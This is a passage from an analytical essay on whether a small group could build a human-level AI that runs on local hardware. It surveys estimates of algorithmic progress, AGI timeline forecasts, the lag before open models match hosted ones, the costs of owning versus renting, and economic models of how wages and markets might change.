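Byrnes asked Greenblatt what progress in language-model algorithms had consisted of. If a new method typically needs thousands of person-years of small improvements, Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years is far too low. If researchers get close to a method's limit soon after finding its main idea, a sudden takeoff is easier to believe.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes to train a model of the same ability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Together, those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

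Most of the rest came from innovations that help more as computing power grows, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same team. The main one was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. If the transformer was twice as efficient as the LSTM in the training runs of 2018 and 20 times as efficient in those of 2025, statistics would show a tenfold improvement over those seven years without any change to the algorithm after 2018.

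In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says that changes to the core algorithm since the transformer have added perhaps another factor of ten. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of two or three, five other well-known changes with less than 1.5 in total, and everything else with about two. He admits that he has never trained a language model.

He checked this against nanochat. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, roughly 600 times as much as nanochat costs, and he suggests this breakdown:

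6 (cheaper chips) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

His numbers are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. On that account, data matters more than any change to the algorithm.

Other estimates are much higher, mainly because they include different things. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and works hard to keep them busy, that work may be counted both as better algorithms and as more computing.

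The highest estimate is for matching a level of ability that another developer has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds annual gains of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the method, and expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. A commenter on the paper objects that this result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their makers had used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them.

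| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year | Time to cut computing 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Changes to the core algorithm after the transformer | 1.3-fold | About 25 years |
| Epoch AI | Better algorithms and data | 2.8-fold | 7 years |
| Amodei | Better algorithms and better use of chips | 4-fold | 5 years |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level | 20-fold | 2.3 years |

A rate as high as the one MIRI gives can't have held for long. Four years of 20-fold annual reductions would have cut the computing needed to match GPT-4 by a factor of 160,000, to less than four times what nanochat uses, yet nanochat only reaches the level of GPT-2.

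A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that Byrnes's low figure leaves out later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A small model with this training can match a much larger one without it, which is an efficiency gain by any ordinary definition. This kind of training took years to develop after the transformer appeared, so including it makes the history of language models look more like Greenblatt's account.

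Many improvements depend on scale, which is the more worrying result for a small group. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek V3's most valuable innovations also work best in large training runs. A new algorithm might likewise look ordinary on ten chips even if it would be remarkable on 10,000, so a small team could have the right idea and drop it. Byrnes answers that the brain's algorithm needs little computing and no huge collection of text, so it would show its strength early. That may be true of brains, but it is an assumption that the first version anyone builds would work the same way.

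Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that these findings could support an argument for or against runaway progress in software, depending on the rest of the model. They are just as ambiguous here. They suggest that small refinements matter less than a good central idea, which supports Byrnes's view, but also that the best central idea so far needed enormous computers before its advantage was clear.

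### Learning from less data

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by age 20, or roughly 290 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, some 50,000 times as many. The brain's greater sample efficiency, or ability to learn from few examples, is one of the best reasons to think that a better algorithm exists.

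But learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less computing. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for each token a person encounters in those 20 years. Meta used about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token to train Llama, roughly a thousandth as many. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the brain's computing goes into seeing and moving. Still, the brain may learn more from each sentence partly because it uses more computing to process it.

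A small group most needs to save computing power. Anyone can download more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so sample efficiency matters less during training than after the machine is in use, when it has to learn an office's habits from a few dozen examples.

Today's networks might also learn more like people do if developers trained them differently. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes using networks with far more parameters than their data seem to require, and training them in large steps with strong penalties against memorising. In some experiments, a network that has memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule after much more training, an effect called grokking. Gwern hopes to produce a similar effect deliberately.

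The proposal is speculative. If it worked, it would remove one reason to expect an entirely new kind of algorithm. But it wouldn't obviously help a group with little hardware, because training an oversized network for a long time takes a lot of computing power.

### Being first or following later

The uniformity of the cortex is the least important of Byrnes's premises for a brain in a box. If intelligence needs several different algorithms, a small machine could run those too, though they would take longer to find. Cheap training matters a great deal, because a small group can't build anything that costs $100 million to train. The brain makes cheap training plausible, but the estimates vary too widely to count on it.

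Byrnes's prediction that a small group would build one first depends mostly on his least well supported premise, that no weaker version would be worth building on a large scale. This premise requires a method that is almost useless until it is nearly finished, while companies with thousands of researchers are looking for anything that beats their current models. If language models stopped improving, those companies would look harder, and they could test a promising idea on 10,000 chips within days.

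A small group could still build a human-level system after a large company had done so. Suppose the company trains the first one with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and efficiency then improves at Epoch AI's rate of 2.8-fold a year. Seven years later, training an equally capable system would take 2 × 10²² operations and cost about $42,000, even if chips got no cheaper. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups and companies could train such a system once the method was known. But by then, a larger developer might have been selling one for years.

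Small teams still find surprisingly cheap methods. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without a neural network that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a predecessor of the game tests that Astra passed. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in each puzzle. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public set, and each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. The leading entries in the 2025 contest did about as well but cost more than 5,000 times as much.

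The two authors had to supply the program's basic ideas about shapes and patterns, and they don't recommend giving up neural networks. When they combined the program with the previous year's winning neural system, the two systems together scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. The program can't read a contract or learn an export rule. A small group is much closer to contributing one useful part of a general system than to building all of it.

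Byrnes's prediction is hard to test in advance, because he expects the decisive method to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it succeeds. The lack of impressive brain-like systems today is therefore only weak evidence against him. A small system that learned a language from about as many words as a child hears, and then learned a trade, would be strong evidence in his favour, but on his account there might be very little time left to study it.

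## When might one appear?

A simple forecast for a brain in a box adds two parts:

date of the box = date a hosted system reaches general human-level reasoning + lag until a model people can own matches it.

Forecasts of the first date range from September 2026 to the second half of the century. Estimates of the lag range from a few months to about three years, so most of the uncertainty is about the first date.

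### The first date

Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks a hosted system is already AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and Brockman left readers to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). That definition is too loose for any evidence to disprove his claim that AGI has arrived.

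The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses more exact milestones. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, an AI company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

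A system that reached the second milestone could do the office manager's job. The first milestone is less relevant, because an AI could be a brilliant researcher and still forget a concession it made to a supplier three weeks earlier.

Other forecasters also now expect earlier dates. Some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). According to *AGI Timelines* (2026), the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was 2060 when users were asked in 2020. By February 2026, it was 2031. The median for "weakly general" AI, which needs broad competence but not human-level ability at everything, was about 2027, so the looser definition made the date about four years earlier.

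Byrnes forecast a different event, the arrival of the new kind of algorithm he expects. In June 2025, he guessed that it was 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050.

The latest dates come from a survey in April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system on sale had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median AI expert expected this in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

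Those dates apply only if it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80 per cent likely. Allowing for the other 20 per cent pushes the experts' median to the late 2050s.

### How much of this is about definitions?

Different definitions of AGI explain much of the disagreement between Brockman and people who think it is still a few years away. They explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the survey's. The survey used a lower threshold, since beating 90 per cent of professionals is easier than beating the top experts.

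It did also require most of the panel to agree that the system qualified, and it set a limit on cost, which could cause a delay, though perhaps a short one. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimates, a system that cost 50 times as much as a person would meet the limit in less than a year. Most of the 20-year gap must therefore be a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

The survey's timing also matters, because the panel answered before Astra was released and before most of 2026's results in mathematics. During the survey, METR added a model that could complete tasks of just over three hours 80 per cent of the time, already close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert had expected the best model to reach by the end of the year.

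A sceptic can still make a good case for a late date. Models do much worse on delegated work than on tests, and nobody has built a system that learns a job over months as an employee does. If building one takes a new idea, past trends can't be used to predict when someone will have it.

AI experts have also been badly wrong by expecting AI to replace workers too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their job, and the same could be true of checking a contract.

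### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

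The table adds two predictions from *AI 2027* that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded.

| Who predicted it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | Proposed solution to one in September 2026; proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
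| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |

This record covers test scores and money, which are easy to check. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. So the record is a reason to expect earlier dates for AI that can solve hard, well-defined problems, but a weaker reason to expect them for AI that can do a month of office work.

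*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts, although progress has been slower than it predicted. Earlier estimates of progress were about 65 and 75 per cent of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has AI going from full automation of programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected developers' computing power and staff to grow more slowly. According to a note added to the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year, and the team's median forecasts were somewhat later.

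AI Futures Project's own forecasts have changed by years within months. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A median date also leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is. Eli Lifland's median in August was January 2030, but he gave a 10 per cent chance of June 2027 or earlier and a 10 per cent chance of October 2070 or later.

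### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The main reason for the group's change in November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

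Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based the estimate largely on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. The main analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9, and alternative analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'.

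Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which leaves out much of what an office manager does.

Even so, the result surprised professional AI forecasters. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

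Estimates for individual programmers vary far more. A METR study published in February 2026 found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, which may well be too high.

A simple formula from the August update shows how much this matters. It assumes that the speed-up beyond normal human speed doubles at regular intervals:

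months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)),

where *u* is today's speed-up and *U* is the speed-up at which an AI counts as an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for the doubling time. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which means May 2028. With the lowest figure from METR's study, the date moves to spring 2030. With the figure from Anthropic's employees, it moves to September 2027.

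Research also speeds up less than programming does, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run. So a doubling in the overall rate of progress, if METR is right about it, matters much more than a doubling in coding speed.

### The lag

The best open-weight models trail hosted ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. *Local Models Within Reach* (2026), by a developer who builds agents on small models, puts the gap at about a year. But the largest open models, such as GLM-5.2 with 744 billion parameters, need a cluster or a very expensive workstation.

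Osman expects a smaller model to match GLM-5.2 on a single RTX 5090 in late 2027, and cites a finding known as the "densing law". In a study of 51 open models, the number of parameters needed for a given test score halved about every three and a half months. The card can hold about 40 billion parameters at four bits each, so the wait would be

log₂(744 ÷ 40) × 3.5 months ≈ 15 months.

Counting from GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, that gives September 2027, slightly earlier than Osman's date. He could still be too optimistic, because the study tested models before the training that turns them into useful agents and used five fairly simple benchmarks. A model that small would also know fewer facts.

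The wait would be longer for ordinary laptops. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, by Pateder, estimates when a model as able as Claude Fable 5 could run on a standard MacBook Air. He assumes that open models are about four months behind and that laptops don't improve. His dates are for matching Fable 5's test scores, and he expects matching its performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

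### Adding the two parts

The table combines three estimates of the first date with three lags. The early estimate is the end of 2027, because the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will outperform experts by then. The middle estimate is the Metaculus median, and the late one is the median from the survey of experts.

The shortest lag, six months, is for test scores on a machine large enough for the best open models. The second, 18 months, adds Pateder's upper figure of a year for real work. The longest, three years, is for one gaming card, and is made up of six months for a large open model to appear, 18 months for developers to shrink it, as in Osman's forecast, and another year for real work.

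| First hosted system | Large machine, test scores (6 months) | Large machine, real work (18 months) | One gaming card, real work (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | End of 2030 |
| Mid-2031 | End of 2031 | End of 2032 | Mid-2034 |
| Mid-2050 | End of 2050 | End of 2051 | Mid-2053 |

If Brockman is right and the first system arrived in September 2026, the same lags give March 2027, March 2028 and September 2029.

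If the first hosted system arrives late, the lag before a version runs on a gaming card hardly matters. If it arrives early, people might wait longer for that version than they did for the hosted system. Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI, and there are signs that AI is speeding up research, so the first two rows are more plausible than the third. The best argument for the third is that lasting learning may need a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

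The sum doesn't apply to Byrnes's scenario, in which the first human-level system runs on a gaming graphics card and so doesn't need to be shrunk. A box could then exist as soon as the algorithm did, sometime between 2030 and 2050 by his estimate, though its inventors might not sell it.

### What could break the sum

The lag could grow if AI speeds up research mainly at the companies that have the best AI. Suppose human-level reasoning is two years away for those companies at the old pace, and open developers are six months behind. If the leaders double their pace and the open developers don't, the leaders will get there in one year and the open developers in two and a half, which triples the lag to 18 months.

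Anthropic argues that Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, have excellent researchers but too little computing power. It says they have kept up by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by distilling American models on a large scale. If so, stricter controls would widen the gap. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in this argument.

Recent results suggest the gap is still small. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the latest Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for Astra, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by November 4. But SemiAnalysis's staff preferred a lower-scoring hosted model to the previous Kimi for daily work, so the practical lag is probably longer than the index suggests.

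Developers could also stop publishing their best models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese model, GLM 6, with the abilities of Claude Mythos. In one scenario the developer publishes it as usual, in another only selected customers get it at first, and in a third it stays inside laboratories and government ministries. The last two would leave owners with older models, unless somebody sold the new one in a sealed machine.

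Governments might make that decision for the developers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that a major government will restrict an AI release by 2030. Such a restriction would do little to delay a box if it covered only one hosted model, but a ban on publishing powerful weights could delay it indefinitely.

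A deliberate pause by the leading companies would postpone the first date. It might also shorten the lag, if open developers kept working and caught up.

Higher memory prices would affect how much a box costs more than when it appears. Osman says that used RTX 3090 cards, which came out in 2020, now sell for more than they did new. But if the number of parameters needed for a given ability keeps halving every few months, one halving would offset a doubling in the price of memory.

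## What would it do to work and markets?

A $6,000 desktop machine that lasts three years costs its owner about 23 cents an hour, and electricity adds 3 cents if the machine draws 200 watts at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. The fastest small machines in StorageReview's tests wrote a total of 40 tokens a second with Qwen 3.8 27B. At that speed, a million tokens cost

$0.26 ÷ (40 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ $1.80.

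OpenRouter's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page on a marketplace for hosted models, lists 23 companies that run the same model. They charge between $0.45 and $3.20 per million tokens written, with a median of $2.20. Owning therefore looks slightly cheaper than renting if the machine runs constantly at 40 tokens a second. It reached that speed only by handling eight requests at once. With a single request, the ASUS version in Voltgrid News's comparison wrote 13 tokens a second. Few offices would keep the machine busy all night.

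| How the owner uses the machine | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight jobs at once, day and night | 40 | $1.80 |
| One job at a time, day and night | 13 | $5.50 |
| Eight jobs at once, office hours only | 40 | $6.80 |
| One job at a time, office hours only | 13 | $21 |

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) looks for the date when the total costs of owning and renting are equal. With steady use, the wait is

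months = price of machine ÷ (monthly hosted bill − monthly electricity bill).

At the median hosted price, the $6,000 machine breaks even after 29 months if it handles eight jobs at once day and night, and after about ten years if it does so only in office hours. Hosted prices are falling quickly, which delays the break-even point, though an owner gets some of the same benefit by downloading better models.

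These differences are small compared with a wage. Suppose an office manager costs the engineering firm $30 an hour, or $4,800 for a 160-hour month. The machine costs about $190 a month, and even a $100,000 DGX Station running constantly would cost about $2,950. If any of these machines could do the manager's job, the firm would save money by buying it. Until then, supervision could cost more than the hardware. An employee on the same wage who spends an hour a day checking the $190 machine's work costs $600 a month, about three times as much as the machine.

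### Why data centres are cheaper

Most of the data centre's advantage comes from sharing, since one pass through a model's parameters can serve many requests. GEICO's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, from the American insurance company, uses a formula called Little's law to show how much sharing is possible:

active requests = requests per second × seconds per request.

Someone who sends a 30-second request every ten minutes has an average of 0.05 requests running, so a private machine would be idle 95 per cent of the time. A thousand such people have an average of 50 running, enough to make good use of several chips. GEICO compares owning to renting a car, which is worth it for a two-week road trip but not for one trip to the shops.

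Small machines also gain less from being shared among users. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, recommends the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, for one user or a few requests at a time.

A company can get some of the same savings by sharing hardware internally. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The developer used hosted Claude models for 28 days, then open GLM models on the company's own chips for another 28. Including labour, the company's chips cost 40 per cent less than Claude if the project paid only for its share of them, but 44 per cent more if it had to reserve them for itself.

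### Why people buy boxes anyway

Ellis (2026) says in *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* that his reasons for buying the machines are "not at all about cost per token". He runs OpenFaaS, a small software company whose customers send it detailed records of their systems when something breaks. The company can't pass these records to an outside AI provider, whatever that provider promises about deleting them. Ellis also worries about what happens to data after it leaves the building, and cites a report in which Anthropic alleged that at least two vendors had been secretly sending their customers' requests to its models.

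He also worries about depending on a supplier. Anthropic's Fable 5 disappeared overnight for users outside the United States, and a provider can also suspend an account. In *3 node home llm lab*, another owner, arknill, concedes that the cloud will be cheaper per token "for years" but likes being able to keep working when Claude has problems.

Ellis began running models locally in 2023 on gaming cards, which gave him constant trouble, and later spent about $12,000 on a professional card. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* describes how he gave a local model a customer's usage data before a contract renewal and found that the customer had been underpaying by a factor of four or five for more than a year. The recovered money alone paid for the card. He would not have sent that data to a hosted model, so the fair comparison for the local model was doing the work by hand or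 leaving it undone.

The card did not replace his Claude subscriptions. The local model once counted 27.3 thousand as 273,000, and another time it repeated the same list of suggestions for half an hour while drawing 600 watts. He checks its work closely and doesn't run long tasks on it unsupervised.

OpenFaaS later bought four DGX Sparks to run larger models, but found the last two hard to justify. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* puts the list price of four at about $18,800 before tax and cables. Other hardware offers a lot of memory for less money. *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) describes a lawyer who runs the large open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on old data-centre chips, at up to 184 tokens a second when it writes code.

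A fixed price can also change how people use the machine. Once they have bought it, running it at full speed costs only about 20 cents in electricity per million tokens. An owner might have it reread every old contract overnight, a job nobody would approve if they had to pay for each page.

### Labour that can be copied

In farming societies, land was scarce and labour was cheap. As factories and machines multiplied, workers became scarce instead. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, attributes the large rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution to this scarcity. Human-level AI could end that scarcity, because companies could manufacture more workers.

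Hanson built a simple model of that change years before his debate with Yudkowsky. In Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economy's output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including buildings and education. The exponents set how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

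While such machines cost too much for anyone to buy, ordinary computers make people more productive, so wages rise with output per person. Once intelligent machines become worth buying, investors keep adding them until they earn no more than any other computer. A person who does the same work can't earn more than the machine, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed, a $30 hourly wage would drop below $1 in ten years.

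With his cautious numbers, output growth meanwhile rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People could still become richer on average if they kept a constant share of the capital, including the machines, but someone whose only asset was the ability to work would become poorer.

The model assumes perfect competition, machines that can be built instantly and never wear out, and AI that can do any job. Hanson also considered dropping the last assumption, so that customers always want some services from real people and spend a constant share of output on them. Wages would then rise with the economy even after machines did everything else. In his example, the economy would double every 27 months.

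### Why wages might rise first

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model the years before AI can do everything. In their model, work consists of many small tasks, all of which the economy needs. People can do any of these tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them.

While machines can do only a few tasks, people are scarce in the rest, and automation raises wages by making the economy more productive. Later there are too many people for the tasks that remain. Some have to compete with machines for work, which pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine earns. In the simplest version of the model, where a person and a unit of machinery do equal amounts of work, this happens when

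share of tasks machines can do > *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* is the number of workers. With four units of machinery per worker, the limit is 80 per cent. Wages collapse at that point even though a fifth of tasks still need people. If investors had built 19 units per worker, wages would hold up until machines could do 95 per cent. Wages therefore depend on a race between inventing new abilities and building the machines to use them. Once machines can do every task, no amount of building can save wages.

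Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover as machinery accumulates |

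The burst scenario best matches a brain in a box, which could do most desk work but could not install a pump. The length of the recovery would matter a great deal to an office manager who had lost a job.

More automation may still raise average pay in today's economy, even as it shrinks workers' share of income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that, in a competitive economy, the share that gives the highest wage depends only on how much capital there is per worker, and it estimates that today's share is above that level. Some industries could lose, however, and inequality could grow.

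Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is less gloomy than Hanson about wages after full automation. A person's work is worth the computing power it saves:

wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to do the same work.

Restrepo concludes that average wages would end up higher than before AGI. But output would grow with the supply of computing while wages would not, so the share of income going to workers would approach zero.

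The two models differ mainly on whether computing stays valuable. In Hanson's, investors build computers so cheaply that each one earns less and less, while in Restrepo's, each unit of computing keeps its value however many there are.

At first, computing would probably be scarce. Restrepo cites an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for all the world's computers. By Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, that would match only a million people. The worldwide figure is a few years old, and AI may need less computing than a brain, but there are billions of workers. Anyone can copy a file of weights in minutes, but replacing 100 million office workers with $6,000 machines would cost $600 billion and require an enormous amount of memory.

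### The work that remains

Suppose paperwork takes up 20 per cent of the engineering firm's working hours, and making and installing pumps takes up the other 80. If every order needs both in the same proportions, free and instant paperwork would let the firm handle at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many orders. To handle more than that, it would need more fitters.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calling the slow tasks "weak links". Their model fits past growth by having fast-improving machines take over tasks from slowly improving people. According to notes from their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for around half of past growth. Yet computers have become vastly cheaper without causing explosive growth, because people still do the work around them. In *A.I. and Our Economic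 Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a calculation that computers do very quickly once a person has decided which matrix to invert.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites modest forecasts from the Jones and Tonetti paper, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30 per cent on the grounds that automation will come earlier.

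A brain in a box would remove some bottlenecks that past computers did not, since it could decide which matrix to invert as well as invert it. It would be much less help with moving, building and repairing things. So the bottleneck argument is strong for a machine with no body, at least until such machines help design good robots. The argument also implies that workers such as fitters would do well for a while. Their work would become more valuable as desk work became cheap, unless too many former office workers trained as fitters.

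### What has happened so far

Most of the good evidence on productivity concerns programmers, and it is mixed. Peng and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with a code-completion tool finished a short, well-defined task 55.8 per cent faster. They also cite a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with newer AI agents but believed they were faster. METR's February 2026 study found small gains.

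The Pegatron case is one of the few direct comparisons of hosted and local AI at work. With the local models, 74.9 per cent of the developer's code changes were repairs to earlier work, compared with 45.9 per cent with Claude. At every level of difficulty, the odds that a change was a repair were 2.6 to 4.9 times higher with the local models. Yet GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, only 5 points below Claude Opus 4.8.

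The result comes from one developer on one project, and Peng and colleagues did not assign the work at random. The local models also used different software and fewer bits per parameter, so the weights may not have caused all of the extra repairs. But the result is still relevant to buyers, because people who run a model themselves usually make the same compromises.

Companies are spending heavily on AI tools. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released Claude Code, its programming agent, in May 2025. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Ellis reports that Uber limited each developer to $1,500 a month per AI tool. If a developer used two tools to the limit, Uber would pay $36,000 a year for them on top of the developer's salary. That is about 11 per cent of the median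 salary there.

Effects on total employment have been small so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. They assume that AI automates a growing share of desk work and that displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and about a tenth of a point to unemployment.

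The gains in a boom could be shared very unevenly. The State of AI, which examined the model's technical report, found a scenario in which income from capital is 81.4 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and workers as a group get almost none of the increase. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements, but they agree with Restrepo's theory about who is paid when machines do the work.

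### Who would keep the money?

Chip and memory makers would probably gain first, because nobody can download their products. In February 2026, Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 without changing the hardware, and blamed the memory shortage. The card that Ellis bought for about $12,000 cost about $15,400 a couple of months later. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns while it is scarce and ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it, which they warn could take a long time.

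The first firms to own a box would also do well. If the engineering firm replaced $4,800 of monthly labour with a $190 machine while its competitors did not, it could keep the difference as profit. But competitors could buy the same machine, download the same model and cut their prices to win orders. Most of the saving would then pass to people who buy pumps. Ellis says this is already happening in software, where strangers have used AI to produce rough copies of two of his company's products.

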